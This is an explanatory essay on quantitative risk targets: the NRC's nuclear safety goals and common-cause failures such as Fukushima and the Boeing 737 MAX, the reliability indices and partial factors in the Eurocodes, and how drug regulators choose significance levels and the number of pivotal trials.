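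According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published in August 2025, industry guidance puts these objectives at 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. Both are far below Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public, though they are goals rather than limits.

It is hard to design a cooling system around a neighbour's risk of cancer, which also depends on the wind, the evacuation and where people live. The NRC therefore uses stand-ins that describe the plant itself:

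| Stand-in | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Severe damage to the reactor core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| Failure of the containment building, if the core is damaged | 1 in 10 |
| Large release of radioactivity before neighbours can evacuate | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |

Multiplying the first two gives the third. A release once in 100,000 years would meet the objective for prompt deaths if it killed, on average, no more than 1 in 20 of the people within a mile.

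The 1986 policy also proposed that a "large release" should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but it did not define the term. NRC staff tried for several years to define it. They concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent, and the Commission let them stop in 1993. The agency's advisory committee had recommended that each lower-level target should simplify the one above without accidentally becoming a new policy. The large-release guideline failed this test, which seems a sensible one for any divided target.

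The benchmarks are also not licensing requirements. In 1990 the Commission decided risk calculations were still too uncertain for that, and told staff to use the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations were adequate. Under draft guidance published in 1997, the NRC would expect a plant with a calculated core-damage frequency above 1 in 10,000 to propose only changes that lowered the figure or left it the same. In a 1997 paper, NRC staff acknowledged that in practice they used the goals without stating any numerical confidence level. The valve buyer specified both a failure rate and how sure the test had to make them, whereas the American safety goals specify only the rate, which the NRC compares with an average of uncertain estimates.

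According to the NRC history, the policy statement has not changed since 1986, but the rules around it are changing quickly, partly because a 2025 executive order required the agency to overhaul them. Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors* describes Part 53, a licensing route published on 30 March 2026 that relies on probabilistic risk assessment and is open to any type of reactor. Companies can still use the older routes. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* reports that the final text changed an earlier proposal on health objectives and expanded the language on alternative ways to assess risk.

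In July 2026 the NRC proposed further changes. Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026) reports that one proposal would delete the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", a US principle similar to ALARP, from the radiation rules but keep the dose limits. The NRC says this follows from reconsidering how it uses the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that every dose of radiation adds some cancer risk in proportion to its size. In the proposal, however, the NRC still calls this model the most appropriate basis for radiation protection, according to the American Institute of Physics. The radiation rule was still a proposal in September, when the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed the final version for February 2027. Another proposal would reform reactor licensing, safety oversight and the choice of sites.

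### Failures with a common cause

HSE's 1992 paper on nuclear risk gives a simple example of how reactor analysts combine failures. In the example, the main pumps supplying water to a reactor's boilers fail once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut itself down, but the shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands. Multiplying the two gives a 1 in 10 million chance each year that the pumps fail and the reactor keeps running. HSE judges this remote enough to need no further precautions, unless one event could affect both the pumps and the shutdown system.

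That exception can matter more than the rest of the calculation. If one pump failure in 1,000 came from a fire or an earthquake that also disabled the shutdown system, the two would fail together about once in 100,000 years, a hundred times more often than the simple multiplication gives.

Adding more backups does not necessarily help much, because a single cause can disable them all. Suppose an emergency pump fails once in 100 demands. Two independent pumps would both fail once in 10,000 demands. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, such as a loss of electricity, both would fail about once in 900 demands. A third pump with the same weakness would barely improve on this, since the shared cause alone would stop all three once in 1,000 demands. HSE's inspectors might therefore ask for one pump driven by electricity and another by steam. Engineers call this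 diversity, as distinct from redundancy, which means having more than one.

The 2011 Fukushima accident showed how wrong it can be to assume that failures are independent. An earthquake cut the power station off from the grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the backup generators and much of the electrical equipment. Three reactors melted down within days of each other. A calculation that treated the loss of the grid, the loss of the generators and the three meltdowns as independent events would have put the probability of the disaster close to zero.

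People can also be a common cause of failure. At Three Mile Island, operators misread their instruments and shut off the emergency cooling protecting the core. HSE worried most about actions like this, which affect several layers of protection at once. It thought good design could keep human and similar factors from raising the chance of a large release as much as tenfold, but said that data on serious misunderstandings were too scarce for reliable estimates. It also warned that a calculated risk of one in a million should be read only as about a hundred times smaller than familiar risks, such as that of dying on the roads at the time, and not as a literal figure.

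Aviation deals with dependence more strictly. The FAA counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the maker can show that they are independent. A shared cause can therefore make a design unacceptable even if the probability of failure is tiny. The circular lists possible shared causes, including fires, leaking fluids, maintenance errors and sensors that feed several systems.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

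A faulty sensor of this kind contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS to compensate. When a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

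Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed manoeuvre and allowed it to move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to low-speed flight and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had still classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as major. The rules allow a major condition to occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, and allow a single failure to cause it. If Boeing had classed the activation as catastrophic, the rules would have forbidden relying on one sensor, however rarely that sensor failed.

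The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation as a problem with the tail controls, for which they already had a procedure, and react within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee found in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to react in a simulator in 2012, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Indonesian crew had probably never heard of it.

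Boeing tested how pilots responded, but its simulations moved the tail without reproducing the sensor failure that caused the movement. In the accidents, the false reading that activated MCAS also set off a stall warning, which shook the control column, and produced conflicting airspeed and altitude readings. The failure that activated MCAS therefore also made it much harder for the pilots to act as the safeguard against it. HSE's multiplication is valid only when there is no such link. MCAS also kept reactivating after the pilots corrected it, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

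The assumption about pilots had some basis. The day before the Indonesian crash, another crew had the same problem in the same aircraft and landed safely, with help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit. The Ethiopian crew knew about MCAS and switched off the electric motor that moved the tail, as the procedure required, but could not move the tail back by hand. One crew in three recovered, far too few for a condition that Boeing was allowed to let happen 30 times a year in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft.

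After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet would have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not change the software. It let the aircraft keep flying and relied on a reminder to pilots while Boeing worked on a fix. The Ethiopian crash happened about three months after that estimate.

The version of MCAS that the FAA approved in November 2020 compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling back on the control column. With these changes, the aircraft depends much less on the crew diagnosing a problem quickly.

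In 2020 Congress passed a law that tightened aircraft certification and included an instruction to document failure modes and pilots' response times clearly. The FAA revised its circular in 2024, partly to carry out that instruction. Makers should now verify that a crew will recognise each warning the safety analysis relies on, and consider what happens if the crew reacts late or not at all. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors. If specialists judge that the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis can assume that the pilots always respond successfully.

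## How do building codes turn a failure probability into a safety factor?

Most structural engineers never calculate a failure probability. They take a load from a building code and multiply it by a safety factor, divide the strength of the structure by another factor, and check that the reduced strength still exceeds the increased load. Code committees choose the factors so that a structure that passes this check should have an acceptably low probability of failure. Europe's codes are the Eurocodes, ten standards numbered EN 1990 to EN 1999. EN 1990 sets the safety targets, and the other nine cover loads, materials, foundations and earthquakes.

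### The reliability index

Engineers call the boundary between adequate behaviour and failure a limit state. In the simplest case, a beam fails when the load S exceeds its resistance R, which is its strength in the same units. Nobody knows either number in advance, because concrete varies from batch to batch and the worst snowfall of the next 50 years has not happened yet. Engineers therefore treat both as random quantities and calculate the chance that S exceeds R (Vrouwenvelder, 2014, *Reliability based structural design*).

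If R and S are independent and each follows a normal curve, the margin R − S also follows one. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the sum of the two variances. The reliability index, β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

β = (mean R − mean S) / √(var R + var S)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x.

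Suppose a beam's strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and the heaviest load it will carry in 50 years averages 25 with a standard deviation of 4. Then β = 25/√(25 + 16), or about 3.9, and the probability of failure is about 5 in 100,000.

An older way to describe this beam is by its safety factor, which is 2 because the beam is on average twice as strong as it needs to be. The safety factor would still be 2 if the standard deviation of the beam's strength were 10 instead of 5, but β would drop to 2.3 and the beam would have a 1 in 100 chance of failing.

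The result also depends on the shape of the curves. If R and S both follow lognormal curves, which engineers often use because strengths can't be negative, the same means and standard deviations give a β of 3.7 and a probability of failure almost twice as high. Engineers would have to test a huge number of beams to find out which shape is right so far from the average. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, Rózsás and Yang, 2022) concludes that data alone cannot settle such choices and that engineers should agree on them as a community. A calculated β is therefore partly a convention, and more useful for comparing two designs than for predicting how many structures will fail.

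### The European targets

EN 1990 sets a higher target where a failure would do more harm. *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts* (De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars, 2023) lists the recommended values, and a presentation by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2008) gives examples of each class. The probabilities in brackets follow from the formula above.

| Consequences of failure | Examples | Target over 50 years | Target over one year |
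|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Greenhouses, farm buildings that people rarely enter | β = 3.3 (1 in 2,100) | β = 4.2 (1 in 75,000) |
| Medium | Homes, offices | β = 3.8 (1 in 14,000) | β = 4.7 (1 in 770,000) |
| High | Grandstands, bridges, concert halls | β = 4.3 (1 in 120,000) | β = 5.2 (1 in 10 million) |

The two targets for homes and offices are meant to express the same level of safety. If a building has a 1 in 770,000 chance of failing each year, and each year is independent, its chance of failing within 50 years is about 50 times higher, or 1 in 15,000. That is close to the table's 1 in 14,000. The other two rows match less well.

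It is reasonable to assume that storms are independent from one year to the next, but not that a structure's strength is. A beam that is weak in the first year is still weak in the second. If nothing varied from year to year, a structure that survived its first year would never fail, and the risk over 50 years would equal the risk over one.

Real structures are somewhere in between. De Vries and colleagues calculated the yearly risk for a concrete bridge that just meets a Dutch target of β = 4.3 over 100 years. Spread evenly, that would be a 1 in 12 million chance of failure each year. In the first year, which was the riskiest, the bridge's β was only 4.9, or about a 1 in 2 million chance of failure. Meeting the yearly target in every year would therefore require a stronger bridge than meeting the target for the whole period. De Vries and colleagues still prefer yearly targets, because a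 target for the whole period could allow a corroding bridge to become very dangerous near the end of its life as long as it was very safe at the beginning.

### From the target to the engineer's check

The beam in the example has a β of 3.9 over 50 years, so it meets the target of 3.8 for an ordinary building. Code writers convert this target into safety factors in three steps, so that engineers can check a design without calculating β.

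Building codes first define characteristic values, which are cautious figures that an engineer looks up or gets from tests. For a material's strength, this is usually the value that 95% of specimens exceed, which in the example is 50 − 1.64 × 5 = 41.8. For a permanent load, such as the weight of the structure, it is often the average, which is 25 in the example. For wind and snow, codes use a value with about a 2% chance of being exceeded in any year.

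Next, they work out design values, which are more cautious still. EN 1990 splits the target β between strength and load using standard weights of 0.8 and 0.7:

Design strength = 50 − 0.8 × 3.8 × 5 = 34.8

Design load = 25 + 0.7 × 3.8 × 4 = 35.6

Finally, they calculate the partial factors, which are 41.8/34.8, or 1.20, for strength and 35.6/25, or 1.43, for load. They print only these factors in the code. The engineer divides the characteristic strength by 1.20, multiplies the characteristic load by 1.43, gets back 34.8 and 35.6, and rejects the beam because the load exceeds the strength.

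So the beam narrowly fails the check even though it meets the target, because the standard weights have to work for every kind of structure. The exact weights for this beam are the standard deviations of its strength and load, each divided by the standard deviation of the margin, which gives 0.78 and 0.62. With those weights, the design strength would be 35.2 and the design load 34.5, and the beam would pass. The JRC (2024) guideline acknowledges that the standard weights will usually be uneconomic in individual cases. This beam would need to be only 2% stronger to pass with the standard weights.

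In the Eurocodes, the usual factors are 1.35 for permanent loads, 1.5 for variable loads such as snow, wind and people, 1.5 for concrete and 1.15 for its steel reinforcement. Most of these factors did not come from the three steps above, so they cannot all be traced back to the target.

### Where the targets came from

Modern building codes inherit much of their safety level from older ones. Taras (2021) traces the rules for structural steel from about 1930. Around 1970, engineers kept the stress in steel below the yield strength divided by 1.5 to 1.7. By about 1990, they divided the strength by a partial factor of 1.1. Multiplying this factor by the Eurocode load factors of 1.35 to 1.5 gives 1.5 to 1.65, almost the same range as before. Taras counts around 70 years of experience with essentially the same nominal level of safety for ordinary grades of steel.

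Keeping a level of safety that has worked is sensible, but it leaves nobody able to say exactly what a factor is for. According to Slobbe and colleagues, most of the Eurocode factors for concrete structures came from expert judgement and comparison with earlier rules, and sound background documents are missing. When researchers asked experts what the factor of 1.5 for concrete was supposed to cover, the experts gave contradictory answers. Past practice also can't show that a structure is unnecessarily strong, because one with far too much steel stands up just as well.

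The Joint Committee on Structural Safety, an international group of specialists, instead derived its targets by minimising total cost, as van Dantzig did for dikes. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the committee's model code, gives these yearly targets:

| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
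| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Low | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

The committee considers the middle value, 4.2, the most common case. EN 1990's yearly target for ordinary buildings is 4.7, which means a failure probability about a tenth as high. Some of this gap probably arises because EN 1990 converts its 50-year target to a yearly one by assuming that the years are independent. Slobbe and colleagues point out that a more realistic conversion would give a yearly figure below 4.7.

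EN 1990 also has no equivalent of the rows in this table. Vrouwenvelder objects that EN 1990's target ignores the cost of extra safety, which in theory should matter, and that the code does not specify whether the target is based on economics or on protecting people. He concludes that code makers have not solved this problem. *Target reliability of new and existing structures*, by Steenbergen, Rózsás and Vrouwenvelder, likewise finds that the targets and time periods in different codes are sometimes inconsistent.

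As with the dikes, the cheapest result overall can be bad for particular people. The committee lists hospitals under large consequences and silos under minor ones. If strengthening is expensive for the hospital and cheap for the silo, the table gives the hospital a target of 3.7 and the silo 4.2, which allows the hospital to be ten times more likely to fail. Fischer, Barnardo-Viljoen and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal and acceptable reliabilities for structural design*, note more generally that targets derived from monetary optimisation do not guarantee acceptable safety for people.

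Their remedy is a minimum level of safety based on what society is willing to pay to save a life. The builder must keep adding strength as long as it saves lives at or below that price, even if the owner loses money. *Target Reliability II*, a set of course slides by Köhler, one of the paper's co-authors, shows that the two calculations have the same form. The economic optimum compares the cost of extra strength with the cost of a failure, while the minimum compares it with the expected number of deaths multiplied by the amount society is willing to pay to save a life.

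Suppose the collapse of a cheap hall would cause €2 million of damage and kill five people on average, and society will pay €3 million to save a life. An owner who counts only the damage weighs extra strength against €2 million, while the minimum is set by weighing it against €15 million, the amount society would pay to save five lives. If both calculations use the same discount rate, the minimum would require a stronger hall than the owner would choose. ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability, has combined the two approaches since 2015.

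This minimum may still be too low. Modern codes set it using the life quality index, which combines a country's income and life expectancy. *Target reliabilities for key members in building structures* (2025) warns that the index may allow higher risks to life than engineers accept today. For members whose failure could kill many people, the paper recommends inferring the target from current Eurocode practice instead.

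The Dutch standard for existing structures starts by limiting the risk to any one person to 1 in 100,000 a year. For ordinary buildings, this leads to a yearly β of at least 3.4, or at most a 1 in 3,000 chance of failure. The two probabilities are consistent if a given person has about a 3% chance of dying when the building fails. The standard converts the yearly β to a β of 2.5 over 15 years, or a 1 in 160 chance of failure. De Vries and colleagues consider this conversion only indicative because it again treats the years as independent.

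That is far more risk than EN 1990 allows in a new building. The usual justification is that strengthening a finished building costs much more than making a new one stronger. This is a good economic argument, but the people inside still face the higher risk, so the limit on individual risk matters more in old buildings.

### Do the codes meet their own targets?

Most factors were not derived from the targets, so they may not meet them. Slobbe and colleagues checked this for the Eurocode formula for the shear strength of concrete slabs and beams without shear reinforcement. (Shear is the tendency of one part of a member to slide past the next.) They generated 15,120 design cases with different dimensions, concretes and loads, and calculated β for each. They then used a computer to find the partial factor that brought β closest to the yearly target of 4.7 across all cases, giving more weight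 to common ones.

For the current formula, the best factor was 1.8, 20% higher than the 1.5 in the code. Slobbe and colleagues conclude that structures designed with 1.5 are on average considerably below the target, provided that their laboratory tests represent real structures. The size of the shortfall depends on their modelling choices. One version of the formula first cuts the predicted strength by about 15%, as a cautious allowance for the formula's own error. In that version, leaving out one disputed source of uncertainty lowered the best factor from 1.53 to 1.42.

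Most of the uncertainty about strength came from the formula rather than the concrete. When Slobbe and colleagues tried a newer formula that agreed better with the experiments, engineers could count on about 13% more strength for the same target. Understanding better how concrete fails can therefore let engineers use less of it.

Each country can set some of the values in the Eurocodes to allow for its climate, its way of life and the level of protection it wants (JRC, 2022). In a European Commission study, *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, Markova, Sousa and colleagues calculated β for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls under the rules of 20 countries. The results matched the recommended targets for the most common types of use, but values overall ranged from 2.9, for a steel and concrete slab in a Latvian theatre or church, to 6.8, for a masonry wall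 in a British sports facility. Taken literally, these are failure probabilities of about 1 in 500 and 1 in 200 billion.

Steel, timber and composite members in theatres, sports facilities and concert halls most needed attention. Crowds gather in these places, so the shortfalls are in some of the buildings where a failure could kill the most people. Markova and colleagues still judged overall reliability to be generally good, partly because a whole structure is normally more reliable than any one of its members.

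A second generation of Eurocodes, which the JRC expected to be available by 2026, gives countries three alternative equations for combining loads. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) tested all three on 810 design cases, using the existing partial factors. The average β over 50 years was 3.74, 3.51 or 3.48, depending on the equation, against a target of 3.8. A β of 3.48 corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 in 4,000, more than three times the probability at the target.

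β varied widely between designs. Even with the first equation, whose average came closest to the target, β ranged from 2.4 to 4.5, which corresponds to failure probabilities from about 1 in 120 to 1 in 300,000. Failure probabilities rise so steeply as β falls that the weakest designs account for most of the expected failures. If β followed a bell curve with the reported average of 3.74 and standard deviation of 0.46, the average failure probability would be about 1 in 3,000, nearly five times the target. JRC notes that an average is a reasonable target for economic purposes, but that a minimum seems more appropriate for protecting people.

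Köhler and colleagues found that separate factors for each type of load would roughly halve the spread:

| Load | Current factor | Recalculated factor |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 1.35 | 1.19 |
| People and furniture | 1.5 | 1.60 |
| Wind | 1.5 | 1.94 |
| Snow | 1.5 | 2.35 |

On these figures, the current rules waste material in structures that mostly carry their own weight, but provide too little protection against snow and wind. Köhler and colleagues call the new factors preliminary and know of no evidence that buildings have failed more often in countries that use the less cautious equations.

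*A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) also gives a good reason not to adopt a snow factor of 2.35 straight away. It found that the official wind and snow maps of several European countries already overstate the loads, and that the current factors meet the targets once this margin is counted. Raising the factors without correcting the maps would add the same margin twice and waste material. But the margin exists only where the maps overstate the loads, and it would disappear if a country corrected its map without changing its factors.

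The second generation of Eurocodes should at least make such disputes easier to follow. JRC's *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024) documents the probability models behind the rules, which were never properly documented for the first generation. The new Eurocode for foundations, slopes and other ground works also explicitly allows engineers to calculate reliability directly instead of using partial factors.

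### Calculated failures and real collapses

These calculations don't predict how many buildings will collapse, because they define failure as the load exceeding the strength at one point in one member, which the building may well survive. Engineers also add safety that the calculation leaves out, for example by rounding dimensions up and ignoring the reserve strength that steel has after it starts to yield. JRC calls this hidden safety and says that it generally makes failures rarer than calculated, leaving aside gross human errors.

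*Comparison of the collapse frequency and failure probability of buildings* (Proske and Schmid, 2022) reports that about 3.3 in a million buildings worldwide collapse each year, leaving out earthquakes and floods. The median calculated probability in the studies it covers was about 10 in a million, roughly three times higher. The comparison is crude, because it mixes countries, building codes and periods, and the individual calculations, including those for earthquakes, ranged from 1 in 10 to less than 1 in a billion billion.

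The observed collapses also include those caused by mistakes, which most calculations leave out. Ren, Terwel and van Gelder (2023), in *Human and organizational factors influencing structural safety*, report that many studies attribute 60–90% of structural failures to human error. If that applied to the worldwide figure, only about 0.3 to 1.3 buildings in a million would collapse each year from causes that the calculations cover. The calculations would then overstate those failures by a factor of between 8 and 32.

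The beam from the earlier example shows why a larger safety factor is a poor defence against mistakes. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone misreads a drawing and the beam is built with half its intended strength. Its average strength would then equal the average load, so it would have a 50% chance of failing. The risk of this mistake adds 5 in 10,000 to the probability of failure, about ten times the original figure. Making every beam 10% stronger would cut the calculated probability by a factor of more than 30, but the total, including mistakes, would fall by only about a third. A design check that caught half of the mistakes would reduce the total by more, without extra material.

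Code writers therefore leave gross errors to quality control, and the JCSS states that its targets don't cover them. Code writers also ask for robustness, which means that damage to one part, whatever its cause, should not bring down the rest. Both measures depend on how people organise the work. Ren and colleagues criticise the construction industry for ending too many investigations at "human error", without asking why the mistake was easy to make or why nobody caught it. In one of their examples, errors reach the finished structure because the project has too little money for design checking. Proske and Schmid add that collapses are much more frequent in some developing countries, where people often blame mistakes and poor training. If that explanation is right, the targets in a modern code are a poor guide to how safe buildings are in those countries.

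## How much proof does a new drug need?

Building codes limit how often structures fail, and drug regulators limit how often they make mistakes, especially approving a drug that does nothing. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to its side effects and may keep them from a better treatment, while rejecting a drug that works harms the patients who needed it. A trial's significance level is the chance that a useless drug passes, and its power is the chance that a drug that works passes.

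### How 5% became the standard

The British statistician Ronald Fisher popularised the 5% level in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers* (1925). Chance alone produces a result two or more standard deviations from the expected value about 1 time in 20, and Fisher called it "convenient" to treat this as the limit of significance. Many scientists already used almost the same threshold, ignoring differences smaller than three "probable errors", an older unit. In 1926 Fisher added that anyone who found 1 in 20 too lax could use 1 in 50 or 1 in 100. He thought a single result at the 5% level was worth following up, but that an experiment established a fact only if repetitions rarely failed to reach the chosen level.

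In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson turned the test into a rule for making decisions. In their method, the tester fixes the rate of false positives in advance and looks for the test with the fewest false negatives. They compared this to a court, which can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and wrote that the balance between the two errors "must be left to the investigator". Regulators combined their method with Fisher's 5% threshold, although Neyman and Pearson's theory gives no reason to prefer that number.

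The usual 5% significance test splits the 5% equally between results that favour the drug and results that count against it. A useless drug therefore has a 2.5% chance of passing, which regulators write as a one-sided level of 0.025. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) still describes this level as common.

### Why the FDA asked for two trials

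In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, Congress required companies to prove through "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that their drugs work. The FDA generally took the plural to mean at least two trials. If a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of passing one trial, it has about a 0.06% chance of passing two. Requiring two trials also blocks some effective drugs, because a drug with a 90% chance of passing each trial has only an 81% chance of passing both.

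One larger trial can do better on both counts. Suppose a company enrolls the patients from the two trials in a single trial and uses a significance level of 0.000625. A useless drug is as unlikely to pass as before, but the good drug passes about 91% of the time.

However, a single trial can't reveal a flaw in its own design, and a second trial may not either if it shares the flaw. The multiplication assumes independence, as it does for a reactor's pumps and shutdown system. If patients can guess from the side effects whether they received the drug, and their guesses affect how much pain they report, a second trial with the same design will probably repeat the error. The FDA draft makes this point and suggests that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than two identical trials.

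### One trial becomes the default

Since 1997, US law has let the FDA accept one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results in a related disease or evidence of how the drug works in the body. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced that this would become the default. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) argued that requiring two trials makes sense if companies are testing inert substances, but companies now usually know a good deal about how a drug works before they begin a large trial. They added that two badly designed trials can mislead as easily as one, and that each pivotal trial (one meant to prove that a drug works) costs between $30 million and $150 million. The FDA may still ask for two trials if a drug's mechanism is vague, or if the first trial measured only a short-term or indirect outcome or had some other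 weakness.

Former officials criticised how the agency made the change more than the idea itself. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes Peter Pitts, a former associate commissioner, asking whom the authors had consulted and what data they had used. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the other factors in the article reasonable but thought it too short to cover all the clarifications a policy needs. Richard Pazdur, who had led the FDA's cancer centre for many years, told The Wall Street Journal that the change and how the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving.

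Califf said that more than half of FDA approvals already relied on one trial plus supporting evidence. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 onwards approvals were most often based on one study, and worried that this weakened the evidence for safety and effectiveness.

European practice is mixed. In a study of recent European approvals reported by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, two or more pivotal trials supported 80 of 101 uses. That count excludes rare diseases and drugs for cancer and the immune system. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single trials since 2001, but wants statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05". Its leaders argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position", according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*.

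The FDA's detailed guidance, published in June 2026, offers companies two main ways to win approval with one trial. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong confirmatory evidence, generally from trials in related diseases or of similar drugs. Otherwise it needs a "highly persuasive" trial, which typically measures an outcome such as death or irreversible illness, loses track of few patients and has similar results across patient groups. The FDA lists the document as a draft that is not for implementation. Comments closed on 22 September, and Clinical Supply Leader still described it as a draft on 3 December.

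### How likely was the drug to work?

In the draft, the significance level also depends on the chance, judged before the trial, that the drug works. If that chance is low, for example because scientists don't understand the disease well, the FDA warns that a single trial at 0.025 may let through too many false positives, and may expect a stricter level.

To see why, let π be the prior chance and α the significance level. Among drugs that pass, the share that are useless is

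(1 − π)α / [(1 − π)α + π × power]

The table applies this to 1,000 drugs, with 90% power in each trial.

| Prior chance | Trials and level | Useless drugs that pass | Working drugs that pass | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | One at 0.025 | 12.5 | 450 | 2.7% |
| 10% | One at 0.025 | 22.5 | 90 | 20% |
| 10% | Two at 0.025 | 0.6 | 81 | 0.7% |
| 10% | One at 0.0028 | 2.5 | 90 | 2.7% |

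The first two rows use the same significance level, but a positive result is about seven times more likely to be false in the second. To bring the share of positive results that are false back to 2.7% with one trial, the FDA would need a significance level nine times stricter, and the company would need about 56% more patients to keep the same power. The draft does not include a stricter level.

BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, found that about 58% of drugs entering the last stage of trials between 2011 and 2020 went on to an application for approval. This suggests that the average prior is closer to 50% than to 10%, and it supports Prasad and Makary's claim that companies rarely test inert substances at that stage. But success rates differ widely between diseases. More than 99% of the Alzheimer's drugs that companies tested between 2002 and 2012 failed at some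 stage.

Priors can also be very low when researchers test many existing drugs in a hurry. *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19* considers priors from 3% down to 1 in 4,000 for treatments tried during the pandemic. By the formula above, almost half of positive results from single trials would be false at a prior of 3%, and about 97% would be false at a prior of 1 in 1,000.

It is awkward to base a legal decision on a precise prior, because nobody can measure the prior for one particular drug and the company benefits from a high one. But a regulator that ignores priors and uses 0.025 for every drug accepts a much higher share of false approvals in some diseases than in others.

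### Choosing the level by its consequences

The prior is only half of what a regulator needs in order to choose a level. The other half is how bad each mistake would be. If approving a useless drug does harm A and rejecting a good one does harm B, the expected harm is

(1 − π) × α × A + π × (1 − power) × B

Loosening the level increases the first term and reduces the second. Take a trial that has 90% power at a level of 0.025, and suppose that the prior chance is 50%. If the trial stays the same size and only the pass mark moves, these levels minimise the expected harm:

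| Relative harm of the errors | Best level | Power at that level |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a useless drug is 10 times worse | 1.0% | 82% |
| Approving a useless drug is 3 times worse | 2.5% | 90% |
| Both are equally bad | 5.3% | 95% |
| Rejecting a good drug is 10 times worse | 18% | 99% |

So for this trial the usual level is right if approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting a good one. That ratio may be reasonable for a new painkiller, but it's hard to defend for a disease that kills most patients within a year and has no treatment.

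Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat made a much more detailed calculation of this kind in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019). They used data on the death and disability each disease causes to estimate the harm of rejecting a good drug, and compared this with the harm from a useless drug's side effects. For pancreatic cancer, the best one-sided significance level was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than usual.

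These figures assume that a drug is as likely to work as not. If only 10% of tested drugs worked and trials had 90% power, a significance level of 25% would make about 71% of positive results false. A looser level could also lower the share of tested drugs that work, by changing what companies choose to test. Suppose a trial costs $100 million. At a level of 25%, testing an inert substance would be profitable on average if approval were worth more than $400 million to the company. At 2.5%, approval would have to be worth more than $4 billion. The calculation for pancreatic cancer is therefore a good argument for a looser level, but not necessarily for one as loose as 25%.

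The FDA accepts the general principle. Its June draft allows a level above 0.025 in some cases, depending on how severe and rare the disease is, whether other treatments exist and how large a trial is feasible. These considerations can conflict with the advice on priors. A drug for a fatal disease that scientists barely understand has a low prior, which favors a stricter level, but missing a cure would be a disaster, which favors a looser one. In the example above, a 10% prior and a tenfold greater harm from rejecting a good drug nearly cancel out, and the best level is 5.6%. At that level, about a third of the drugs that passed would be useless. That is acceptable given those values, though doctors and patients would need to know about it.

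Some scientists want a stricter standard for everyone. In *Redefine Statistical Significance* (2018), Daniel Benjamin and 71 colleagues proposed lowering the usual two-sided level from 0.05 to 0.005 for claims of new discoveries. They calculated that, under plausible assumptions, a p-value of 0.05 multiplies the odds that an effect is real by only about 2.5 to 3.4, while a p-value of 0.005 multiplies them by 14 to 26. A study would need about 70% more participants to keep 80% power at the stricter level.

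Daniel Lakens and 87 colleagues replied in *Justify Your Alpha* (2018) that no single significance level suits every study, and that researchers should explain their choice before they collect data. This seems the better view for drug approval, because the harm from each error differs so much between diseases. Benjamin and colleagues excluded policy decisions from their proposal. The old requirement for two trials was also stricter than their proposed level. A useless drug has about a 6 in 10,000 chance of passing two ordinary trials, compared with 25 in 10,000 for passing one trial at a two-sided level of 0.005.

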